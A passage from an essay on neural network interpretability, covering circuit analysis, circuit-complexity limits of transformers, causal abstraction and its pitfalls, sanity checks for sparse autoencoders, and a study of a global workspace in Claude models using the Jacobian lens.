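They therefore suggest that neuroscientists study how the brain learns, and spend less effort describing what its connections compute after learning. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording had already proposed in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016) that the brain optimises a variety of cost functions, which play the role of the loss in machine learning. Blake Richards and colleagues similarly argued in 2019 for explaining the brain through its objectives, learning rules and architecture.

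This argument credits the training regime as much as the design. Lillicrap and Kording themselves say that most of the information in a working network comes from the data. The recipe also doesn't fully determine what a particular network will compute, since random initialization determined which of the small Pythia models learned to continue a repeated sequence.

A claim that a network plans or composes is also a claim about one procedure, and not about everything the network knows. The procedure may have a short description even if the facts about balloons have none. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, found such a description for a small transformer that solved 98% of new puzzles similar to Lake and Baroni's. Suppose that A means red, B blue, C green and D pink, and that a worked example gives "C S D" the answer pink,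 green. The question is "B S A". The network's attention heads do roughly this:

1. Each letter in the examples picks up the position of the same letter in the question, so B gets "first" and A gets "third".
2. Each colour picks up the position from its letter, so blue gets "first" and red gets "third".
3. In the worked answer, each colour picks up the position of its letter in "C S D", so pink gets "third" and green gets "first".
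4. To produce its first output, the network attends to the first colour of the worked answer, which is pink, and reads "third".
5. It then looks for the colour that got "third" in step 2, and outputs red.

Repeating the last two steps for the second colour gives blue. When Tang and colleagues ablated the heads behind step 1, the information about positions disappeared from the heads behind step 2. Ablating the heads behind step 2 removed that information from the head that selects the output. They could also steer the network's answers predictably by editing its activations.

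Nobody could have inferred this procedure from the design, which specifies only that the network has two layers for reading the puzzle and two for writing the answer, with eight heads in each. Finding it is still a small success, because the network was tiny and its answers had at most five colours. Willkomm and colleagues note that the circuits known so far cover individual tasks, such as applying one function, rather than a whole grammar.

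Training can make a network simpler. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples, appears to make no progress for a long time, and then suddenly starts to answer new examples correctly. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), measures of the network's internal complexity usually fall during this change. The evidence from small networks suggests that some of the procedures in a large model's weights can be described briefly, although Lillicrap and Kording may well be right that a full account of those weights will never be short.

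### What a fixed number of layers rules out

A 34-layer transformer applies the same 34 layers to a prompt of ten tokens as to one of ten thousand, whatever its weights. A longer prompt gives the network more vectors to process in parallel, but it doesn't allow a longer chain of steps that each depend on the one before.

To work out which tasks need longer chains, theorists compare neural networks with Boolean circuits. These are diagrams of simple gates that pass on a yes or a no, and they have nothing to do with the learned circuits of interpretability research. Two classes of problems are important here:

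- **TC0** contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input. A gate can check whether at least a certain number of its inputs are "yes", and the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the length of the input.
- **NC1** contains the problems that circuits can solve when each gate has at most two inputs but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length.

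Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, and most theorists believe that NC1 contains others as well.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that TC0 circuits can simulate a single pass through any transformer with a fixed number of layers. Their proof assumes that the precision of the network's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. Practical models meet this condition because they use the same numerical precision for short and long prompts.

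Such circuits probably can't keep track of five cups as someone shuffles them. Each move rearranges the cups in one of 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways, and the order of the moves matters. For example, swapping the first two cups in ABCDE and then the second and third gives BCADE, while making the same swaps in the opposite order gives CABDE. A person would remember the current arrangement and update it after every move, which takes as many steps as there are moves.

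Theorists call this problem NC1-complete, which means a very simple circuit can translate any problem in NC1 into it. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) states the theorem in a form that holds even if the only question is whether all five cups have returned to their starting places. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses shuffles as a model for state tracking in general, including following a story or working out what a computer program does. If a transformer of fixed depth could follow the cups through a list of any length in a single pass, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. With four cups or fewer, this doesn't follow, because those shuffles break down into simpler parts that a shallow circuit can combine.

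The exclusion therefore rests on the assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ, which was still unproved in August 2026. Existing results come surprisingly close to what a proof would need. Consider the problem of deciding whether the number of "yes" inputs is odd. For n inputs, a circuit of depth d made of threshold gates needs at least roughly this many wires:

n^(1 + c^(−d)), with c ≈ 2.41

Lijie Chen and Roei Tell proved in 2019 that bounds of the same form for an NC1-complete problem, with c arbitrarily close to 1, would show that the two classes differ. By August 2026, nobody had published a bound with c below 2.41 for either problem.

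Even if the assumption is true, the limit concerns lists of unlimited length. For any given length, a deep enough transformer could track the cups by combining neighbouring moves in pairs, so that eight moves become four, then two, then one. Ten rounds are enough for 1,024 moves. Combining two moves means looking up one of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries in a table, which an MLP could store. So if a 34-layer model loses track of the cups after 20 moves, the theorem doesn't explain why. More likely, training never found suitable weights. Depth can be a tighter constraint in very small networks. For example, one-layer transformers have difficulty continuing a pattern from earlier in the text.

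A state-space model looks better suited to the cups, since it carries a state from one token to the next. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) argues that this appearance is misleading. In the simplest version, the state h starts at zero and changes by the same linear rule at every token x:

h_t = A·h_(t−1) + B·x_t

After three tokens, the state is

h_3 = A·A·B·x_1 + A·B·x_2 + B·x_3

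The model can compute this as one sum, without going through the steps in order, so it doesn't gain the long chain of dependent steps that the cups seem to require. Mamba lets the current token influence the rule, but only by rescaling each entry of the state separately. Unlike shuffles, rescalings have the same combined effect in any order. Mamba's computation also falls within TC0. *The Illusion of State* describes a small change that removes the limit by letting the current token determine the whole matrix A. A single layer with this change learned to combine shuffles, as a conventional recurrent network can. In 2024 it was an open question whether such designs would be practical for large language models.

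A transformer can get past the limit without any change to its design by writing out intermediate results. If it writes down the arrangement of the cups after every move, each arrangement becomes part of the input for later passes. For a list of 1,000 moves, it makes at least 1,000 passes through all its layers. In a later paper, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can follow the cups this way if the number of written tokens grows in proportion to the input. If the number of tokens can grow polynomially, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

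Fixed depth therefore limits what a language model can work out before it produces its next token, including how many moves ahead it could search. This limit doesn't apply in the same way to a model that can reason at length in text, and fixed depth provides no evidence that a model searches ahead at all.

### Loops and the unfolding argument

Some theories hold that consciousness requires recurrence. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory says that people see something consciously only when later areas of the visual brain send signals back to earlier ones. According to integrated information theory, a system whose connections all run one way has no consciousness. In a single pass through a standard transformer, no signal goes back to an earlier layer. If these theories are right, the design might seem to rule out conscious access, whatever the network has learned.

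A loop and a stack of layers can perform the same computation. A loop that applies a block F three times to an input x computes F(F(F(x))), and so do three separate layers that each have the weights of F. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) replaces the separate blocks of an image-recognition network with a single block applied T times, and describes the result as an ordinary T-layer network with shared weights. A recurrent network that reads one token at a time also unrolls into a stack of layers with shared weights, except that each layer also receives the next token.

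A loop can run for as long as the input requires, but an unrolled network needs enough layers from the start, so the number of steps must be fixed in advance. Within that limit, the loop and the unrolled network compute the same intermediate vectors and outputs. A standard transformer can therefore run a recurrent procedure for a fixed number of steps if training gives its layers suitable weights.

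Adrien Doerig and colleagues based their "unfolding argument" on this kind of equivalence in 2019. They assume that experiments on consciousness depend on what subjects report or do. For any recurrent network that runs for a limited time, there is a network without loops that produces the same outputs from the same inputs. If one reports seeing a red square, so does the other. No experiment that relies on reports could show that the recurrent network is conscious and the one without loops isn't. Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories which tie consciousness to recurrent wiring are either false or impossible to test.

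Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues replied that the argument takes too narrow a view of the evidence. Scientists can compare people's experiences with their brain activity, then use the theory that best explains those cases to judge systems whose reports they don't trust. They can also tell a loop from its unrolled copy by interfering with it, because damage to the shared block changes every step of the loop, while damage to one layer of the copy changes only one step. But it is hard to see why this difference should matter to consciousness unless one already accepts a theory on which it does.

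The disagreement depends on what a theory means by recurrence. A stack of layers can count as recurrent if the theory means that a system repeatedly processes the same information, but not if it means that physical signals return to the same place. For the physical meaning, a diagram of the network may be the wrong thing to examine, since the same chip can run both a looped network and its unrolled copy. A language model that writes text also has another kind of loop, because each token it produces becomes part of its next input.

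Training can also push separate layers towards a repeated computation. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) compares the internal vectors at every pair of layers in a range of image-recognition transformers whose layers don't share weights. The layers fall into a few consecutive groups with similar vectors. The researchers then trained simplified copies that apply each of a few blocks repeatedly. For DINOv2, a widely used vision model, a copy with two blocks recovered 96% of the original's ImageNet accuracy, and a copy with three recovered 98%, measured with a linear probe on each network's final vectors.

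Training with stochastic depth, which randomly skips layers, makes the groups more distinct. This is good evidence that something close to recurrence can develop in a design without loops, and that two networks with the same architecture can differ in how recurrent their computation is.

The evidence for DINOv2 itself is less direct, because a looping copy can imitate it closely even if DINOv2 does something different at each layer. The similarity between neighbouring layers makes that less likely, but the similarity could also arise because each layer adds only a small change to the same residual stream.

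## When a network can be said to run a given algorithm

A looping copy of DINOv2 can closely imitate the original without using the same procedure. To say that a network runs a particular algorithm, we have to match the network's activations to the algorithm's steps. If any matching is allowed, the claim is empty, as philosophers noticed long before research on language models.

### A rock that runs every program

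The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality* that every ordinary physical system runs every finite automaton, a simple program with a limited number of states. Shagrir compares this with John Searle's claim that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor.

Suppose a program switches a light between red and green once a second. A rock is never in the same physical state twice, because its temperature and surroundings keep changing. Call its states over four seconds r1, r2, r3 and r4. If we count r1 and r3 as "red" and r2 and r4 as "green", the rock has gone through the program's states in the right order. We could label the rock's states to match any other program in the same way.

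Chalmers (1996) replies in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that a mapping must cover what the system would have done in other circumstances as well as what it actually did. A calculator that adds 3 and 5 would have displayed 9 if someone had entered 3 and 6. Putnam's mapping covers only the states the rock actually went through, so it implies nothing about what the rock would have done otherwise.

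This requirement is still too weak for very simple programs. A rock with a clock and a dial attached could meet it for any program that takes no input, so Chalmers also requires that separate parts of the program's state correspond to separate parts of the physical system.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), Bishop defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim: over a limited time, any ordinary system goes through the same states as a given program running on one particular input. He is arguing against the idea that running the right program is enough for consciousness. His objection matters less for claims about a network's algorithm, because they cover many inputs and researchers can run the network on them.

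### Swapping an intermediate value

Chalmers's requirement is easier to test in a neural network than in a rock, because researchers can change an activation and rerun the rest of the network. Atticus Geiger and colleagues have developed this idea since 2020 under the name causal abstraction. A researcher proposes an algorithm, and a mapping from the network's activations to the values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding activations in the network.

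Suppose that a network adds three numbers, and the proposed algorithm first computes s = a + b and then s + c. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2, 3, which gives 6, and on 4, 1, 7, which gives 12. Next, they take the activation that supposedly holds s from the second run and put it into the first. In the algorithm, s changes from 3 to 5, so the answer should be 5 + 3 = 8. Other accounts of what the activation holds predict other answers:

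| What the activation holds | Predicted answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| nothing that affects the answer | 6 |
| a + b | 8 |
| b + c | 9 |
| the final answer | 12 |

The researcher repeats this with many pairs of inputs. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is

swaps where the network gives the algorithm's answer ÷ all swaps

If 87 of 100 swaps match, the score is 87%. Some swaps can match even if the activation is useless. With random digits from 0 to 9, two pairs have the same sum 6.7% of the time, so an activation with no effect would score 6.7%. An activation that holds the final answer would score 10%, because the swap matches whenever the two runs have the same third number. On a yes-or-no task, guessing can score about 50%.

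Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, take a score of 100% to show that the algorithm faithfully explains the network's behaviour under the swaps performed. Researchers rarely reach 100%. In an earlier study of how the language model Alpaca solves a simple reasoning task, scores were around 85%, even on inputs unlike those used to find the mapping.

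A variable need not have neurons of its own. Researchers therefore apply a reversible function φ to the activation h, swap some entries of the result, and then undo φ:

h_new = φ⁻¹(φ(h_first), with some entries taken from φ(h_second))

Distributed alignment search trains φ so that the results of the swaps match the algorithm as often as possible. Researchers usually restrict φ to rotations, which allow a variable to lie along any direction or group of directions.

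### Mappings that do the work themselves

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map φ to be a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if φ can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it.

The result depends mainly on two of its assumptions. At each layer, every input must produce a different activation, and every possible output must be reachable from some activation. An unrestricted φ can then act as a lookup table. The activations identify the inputs, the inputs determine what the algorithm would output after the swap, and φ⁻¹ can supply an activation that makes the network produce that output. This is close to Putnam's trick with the rock, except that this mapping also passes a test of what would happen after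 a swap.

Sutter and colleagues trained a small three-layer network to take four short vectors and determine whether the first two match if and only if the last two match. It did this almost perfectly. The natural algorithm for this task checks each pair and then compares the results. When φ was a rotation, the swap scores for this algorithm fell substantially at the third layer. When φ was a ten-layer network, they were nearly perfect at every layer. The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but the most complex mappings also scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

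The results on language models were more extreme. The task was again to identify who received the drink from John, and the proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order of the two names. With a complex φ, randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters, scored 100%. In the largest model, an eight-layer φ gave nearly perfect scores throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps.

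A rotation gave much more sensible results. Its score followed the model's performance fairly closely and approached 100% only in the fully trained model. But the score was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the rotation may have supplied part of the solution. Rotations are also a safe choice only if the network stores the relevant information along directions, and some networks appear to store some concepts in other ways. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex φ should be allowed to be.

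Testing the mapping on new inputs is another safeguard. When the researchers fitted a complex mapping φ on one set of names and tested it on different names, its score was low. They describe the perfect mapping in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. A high score therefore means little by itself, but the theorem doesn't undermine a high score from a simple mapping that also works on inputs it wasn't fitted to.

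### Many explanations for one small network

Even a strict mapping can leave several possible explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check for "the first but not the second" and for "the second but not the first", and accept either. The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit.

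They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then asked which logical operation each unit in a circuit might be performing, and found an average of 535.8 complete interpretations that fitted each circuit. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for units that could hold the intermediate values. Each algorithm had at least one mapping with a perfect swap score, and the two algorithms had 159 different ones in total.

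Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 in networks with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping with a perfect score, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

The task accounts for some of this. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so many descriptions of a unit will fit everything it does. Some of the 85 circuits may also differ only by a connection that has no effect. Networks that learned several logical operations at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four operations, which suggests that fewer explanations fit more complex behaviour. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Researchers can't try every circuit in a large language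 model, so nobody knows how many would work.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why several explanations may fit. The evidence may be too limited to identify the right one, in which case it helps to consider a narrower set of explanations. Or the network may do the same job in several ways at once. More than one explanation can then be true, and researchers need finer interventions to tell the pathways apart. Wu and colleagues give a small example of this second situation, in which a network that computes x − x + x copies its input in two ways.

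Méloux and colleagues question whether an explanation has to be unique. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations that posit different underlying entities and make the same predictions. If the aim is only to predict or control a network, any explanation that allows this may be good enough. But a claim that a network plans is about which procedure the network runs, so it has little support if an explanation without planning fits equally well.

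Finding out whether two networks run the same algorithm may be easier than finding out which algorithm they run. Sun and Toneva count two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. When two models match in this sense, researchers can study the smaller one and apply what they learn to the larger. Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters, for example, matched on the task with John and Mary.

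The method can also compare tasks. Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word with how it identifies parts of speech. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity was 0.48 across all tokens, and significantly higher when the next token was a closing bracket or a mark that ends a sentence. But for language models, the comparison starts from a circuit that researchers have already found. If a model has many adequate circuits, the result may depend on which one they chose.

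### A swap that opens an unused path

Restricting the mapping to a single direction doesn't rule out every false result. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

(h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3

Suppose a network takes a number x, has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third carries the signal. A researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in the value from a run on 5, along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the input had been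 5. But the patch leaves the third unit unchanged and alters the output through the second unit, which is inactive in every unpatched run.

A transformer's design makes this kind of mistake likely. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden units but adds a vector of length 768 to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations therefore have no effect on the output, whatever the weights are.

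Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction in one of these MLPs that encodes which of the two names comes first. GPT-2 Small normally gives the correct name about 33 times the probability of the other. Patching along the direction they found reduced this preference by 46.7%, measured in log-odds. But replacing the MLP's entire activation strengthened the preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%.

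They also patched along a direction in the residual stream, which reduced the preference by 140.7%, so on average the model came to prefer the wrong name. In a similar removal test, the reduction was still 127.5%.

Wu and colleagues object that the removal test can reject a good direction. When they applied it to the third unit of the toy network, which actually carries the signal, the patched output was 1.8 instead of 5. The output is 1.8 only if the remaining part of the direction is left at its shortened length. Rescaling that part to length 1 gives 5, but doing the same for the misleading direction also gives 5, because what remains of it points the same way. The removal test can't distinguish the two directions in this network, and Makelov and colleagues themselves describe the toy network's distinction between them as artificial.

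Wu and colleagues' other objection concerns GPT-2, where patching along the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. They regard this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several parts of a model often contribute to the same task, so a part can matter without changing the answer by itself. On either view, the result is poor evidence that this MLP passes information about which name came first to the rest of the model. If it did, replacing the whole activation should have had some effect. Two parts of the MLP could both carry the information and cancel each other out, but Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because it would probably have to happen in many MLPs.

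### Readable features in random networks

Researchers sometimes claim only that a network has learned certain concepts, without naming an algorithm it runs. They often look for these concepts with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. To check whether a direction stands for a concept, they show a second language model passages that activate the direction and ask it for a description. They then test whether the description helps a language model predict which words in other passages activate the direction.

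Heap and colleagues used this procedure on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also replaced the trained weights with random ones that had the same mean and variance. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. As a further control, they gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, and the scores fell to near chance.

This control suggests why random networks do so well. A network with random weights still represents the word "the" consistently, and a direction that responds only to "the" is easy to describe. In later layers, directions in the trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those in the random models still responded to only one or a few. The readability score did not capture this difference. Heap and colleagues don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing learned in training, and their scores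 separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models. Other researchers found a clear difference between trained and random networks in one-layer language models and in chess models.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reversed the control by using trained language models, including Gemma 2 2B, and fixing parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for readability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of whether editing the features has targeted effects on the model, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. In one version, the directions could still move by up to about 37° from their random starting points, so some learning was possible. Even so, it's worrying that they scored about the same as fully trained autoencoders on a test based on interventions.

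Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tested accounted for about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions.

### Five checks for a claim about an algorithm

These failures suggest what researchers should check before they say that a network runs an algorithm. For the network that adds three numbers, the checks would be:

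1. **Causal effect.** Changing the activation that supposedly holds a + b changes the answer as the algorithm predicts. Replacing the whole component that contains it also has an effect.
2. **An untrained network.** The same analysis, with the same freedom to choose a mapping, scores much lower on a copy with random weights.
3. **New inputs.** A mapping fitted on some numbers still works on numbers that played no part in fitting it.
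4. **A limited mapping.** The researchers decide how complex the mapping may be before they see the scores. If they try several levels of complexity, they report all the results.
5. **A rival algorithm.** The swaps include cases where other plausible algorithms predict different answers, such as 8 for a + b and 9 for b + c.

Researchers used the last check to distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, two algorithms that predict different responses to small changes in the inputs. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) applies it to messages between the parts of a network. The rival should be a serious alternative, because beating an algorithm that nobody would expect the network to use adds very little evidence.

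If an untrained copy of the network, with random weights, passes the test as easily as the trained network, the result is not evidence of learned computation. The method may find the algorithm in any network, as Sutter and colleagues' complex mappings did, and then the claim that the network runs the algorithm is unsupported. But the architecture may also supply the property, in which case the claim is still supported. In a language model, for example, changing a later word never affects the activations at earlier positions, and a random copy would pass a test for this because the design guarantees it.

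More specific controls can help separate these cases. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests randomising a single block of layers, or repeating the analysis on partly trained checkpoints. In one comparison, Heap and colleagues kept the trained embedding and randomised everything else, which tests how much of a result comes from the word vectors alone. *The Dead Salmons* describes a comparison with random weights as a low bar, because a method can pass it and still fail to single out one explanation.

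The spider experiment meets these standards fairly well. Its swaps had the predicted effect on many questions, and their timing counted against one rival explanation. The mapping was also constrained, because the directions came from a general method for finding what makes the model more likely to say a given word, not from a search for swaps that would succeed. But many of the swaps failed, so the two-step algorithm is at best an incomplete account of what these models do.

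## Global workspaces in the residual stream

The spider experiment was part of a larger project by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic to find out whether language models have a global workspace. In July 2026 they reported, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, that several Claude models have something that serves many of the same functions. A transformer has no separate part for this, so if they are right, the models learned it.

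### Four conditions for a workspace

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, starts from the fact that people are unaware of most of what their brains do, such as recognising a face or keeping their balance. According to the theory, many specialised processes run in parallel, and their results compete to enter a shared workspace. The results that get in become available to all the processes, including those for speech and memory. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) uses this competition to explain how people can fail to see a person in a gorilla suit. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed a version for the brain, in which neurons with long connections spread the selected information across the cortex.

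Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on its findings. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long sum up the theory in four conditions:

1. The system has several specialised modules that work in parallel.
2. The modules connect to a workspace with limited capacity, which creates a bottleneck.
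3. The workspace broadcasts its contents to all the modules.
4. What enters the workspace next depends partly on what it already contains.

The fourth condition matters for tasks with several steps. For example, if someone adds 4 and 17 in their head and then doubles the result, 21 has to enter the workspace first, and its presence there has to cause 42 to enter.

All four conditions concern access, meaning which information a system can use for reasoning, report and control. Whether such a system also has subjective experience is a separate question, and the main concern of The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, which objects that no result could show that J-space is the wrong measure of consciousness.

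### Does the residual stream qualify by design?

The residual stream resembles a global workspace in that every layer reads from it and adds to it. But a global workspace is also supposed to have limited capacity, and in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Butlin, Long and colleagues doubted that the stream is a bottleneck, since it is as wide as each layer's input and output vectors.

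An MLP like those in GPT-2 Small has more hidden units than the residual stream has dimensions, so it has to compress the hidden units' outputs. This limits what one layer can add, but the limit is much weaker than making information compete for a few places. Each position also has its own vector, and later positions can attend to all earlier ones, so the total storage grows with the length of the text.

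The residual stream only partly meets the broadcast condition. A result from layer 20 can reach layer 21 and above, at the same position and at later ones, but it can reach lower layers only if the model outputs a token that conveys it. *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) reports that several people had concluded that standard language models lack a global workspace, and adds that engineers could build one in.

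These doubts apply to the residual stream as a whole. Training could still create a narrower workspace within it, if a small share of the vector had a format that many components can read and the rest carried information that only a few use. The same architecture with different weights might have no such division, so we can only find out whether it exists by experimenting on trained models.

### How the Jacobian lens works

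Scientists usually find out whether a person was conscious of something by asking them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore started with the information that a model is ready to put into words, then tested whether this information also has the other properties of a workspace.

Let h_l(t) be the vector at position t on reaching layer l. If a researcher adds a small change δ to it, the change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector at the same position and at later ones. For a small enough δ, the effect at position t′ is nearly proportional to δ:

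change in h_final(t′) ≈ [∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t)] · δ

The expression in brackets is a Jacobian, a matrix that lists how much each number in the final vector changes for a slight change in each number of the earlier one. It differs from prompt to prompt, so the researchers took an average:

J_l = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t) over prompts and positions, with t′ ≥ t

The lens averages effects over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, which keeps the effects that are similar across contexts and cancels the others. Suppose moving the vector along one direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 in one prompt and by 1 in another, while moving it along a second direction raises the score by 3 in the first prompt and lowers it by 3 in the other. The averages are 1.5 and 0, so the lens picks out the first direction, although the second has the larger effect in both prompts.

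Multiplying J_l by the unembedding matrix W_U gives a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The row for "spider" is the J-lens vector for that word. To read an activation h, the researchers compute

softmax(W_U · norm(J_l · h))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling of its final vector. They then look at the words with the highest scores.

An older method, the logit lens, applies W_U directly to the activation, as if J_l changed nothing. It gives similar readings in the last several layers but becomes unreliable earlier. The tuned lens fits a linear map that predicts the model's output from each layer, and it tends to show the answer rather than the steps leading to it. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains why in another of the commentaries. A fitted map learns what usually follows from the current contents, while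 a Jacobian measures the effect of changing those contents very slightly, which leaves little room for further inferences.

The lens has vectors only for single tokens, so it cannot show a multi-token word in full. When the hidden step in a question was "photosynthesis", it showed the fragment "phot".

J-space consists of the vectors that one can build from a few J-lens vectors:

x = a_1·v_1 + a_2·v_2 + … + a_k·v_k, with every a_i ≥ 0

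The researchers usually set k to 25 or less. Without a limit, J-space would usually be the entire stream, because there are more tokens than dimensions and the J-lens vectors together usually span it. Commenters on *A global workspace in language models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, point out that the name "J-space" is therefore misleading. J-space isn't a separate set of dimensions, and when k is 25, adding two of its members can produce a vector that needs 50 J-lens vectors and so falls outside it.

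The definition lets researchers split any activation into a J-space component, which is the nearest vector in J-space, and a remainder. They can then test which of the two the model uses.

### Reports and hidden steps

In the simplest test, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens. When they swapped the activation's components along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors, the model answered "Rugby". The lens's definition nearly guarantees this result, since each of its vectors is a direction that makes a particular word more likely.

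They also derived a vector for each concept without the lens, using the model's activations after it was asked to "Tell me about" the concept. The J-space component accounted for only 6–7% of the variance of these vectors. Yet swapping one concept for another along this component brought the new word into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for a change of the same size along the rest of the vector.

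The results on reasoning are more surprising, because the definition doesn't imply that the direction for saying "spider" is also the one the model uses to look up how many legs a spider has. The researchers tested 90 two-step questions with probes for the hidden concept, and split each probe in the same way. Swapping along the J-space component produced the answer for the new concept in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the remainder, even though the remainder made up most of the probe. When the researchers also held the concept's J-space activity at its original level, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%, so most of its effect had apparently come from later layers putting the concept back into J-space.

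To test broadcast, they asked the model several questions about the same thing. If the model represents France in a shared format, a single swap from France to China should change its answers about the capital, the language and the continent, and in their example it did. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap made the new answer the top-ranked one in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength.

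These totals combine subjects with very different results. At normal strength, the swap succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with numbers. Swaps generally worked better when the original concept was strongly present in the lens. The model may calculate with small numbers outside J-space, or represent them in a way that the vectors for number words don't match. The evidence for broadcast is therefore strong for countries but much weaker for concepts in general.

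### The same information in different tasks

If J-space is a workspace, routine processing should be able to continue without it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by giving Sonnet 4.5 short passages in languages such as Spanish and asking different questions about them. They replaced "Spanish" with "French" in J-space, but only at the positions of the question.

The model then identified the passage as French. It named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language, gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola", and gave the franc instead of the peseta as the currency before the euro. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected an inserted French sentence. Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to the direct questions almost every time but had little effect on continuing the text or detecting inserted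 sentences.

The passage still contained plenty of evidence that it was Spanish. Both the continuation and the answer about which language it was could draw directly on that evidence, yet the answer followed the swap. The two tasks evidently use the same information through different pathways.

In a second experiment, the model couldn't get around the swap this way, because the researchers applied it at every position. They gave the model text with lines of a fixed width, which it has to continue by tracking how many characters are in a line. The model broke its lines in about the right place. Almost no number words appeared in the lens, and a swap from the forties to the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the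 number, the answer changed from F to S, although the model never wrote the number.

In a related psychological test, people have to avoid an obvious response. The researchers gave the model sentences such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked it to name a country *not* described. Removing the J-lens vector for "France" from the first part of the middle layers made the model about five times as likely to name France by mistake. The same removal had almost no effect when the task was to name the country described. The model apparently needs this early signal to avoid naming France, but not to name it.

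Ablating many J-lens directions at once gives broader but less clear evidence. The researchers applied the ablation from the two-step question test to 14 tasks. Even with the widest ablation, the model kept nearly all its ability to judge grammar, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage. On translation, summaries, analogies, sonnets and simple ciphers, it scored well below the smaller model Haiku 4.5. The ablated model's school mathematics scores fell much less when it wrote out its working, which fits the idea that text can replace some of the internal storage.

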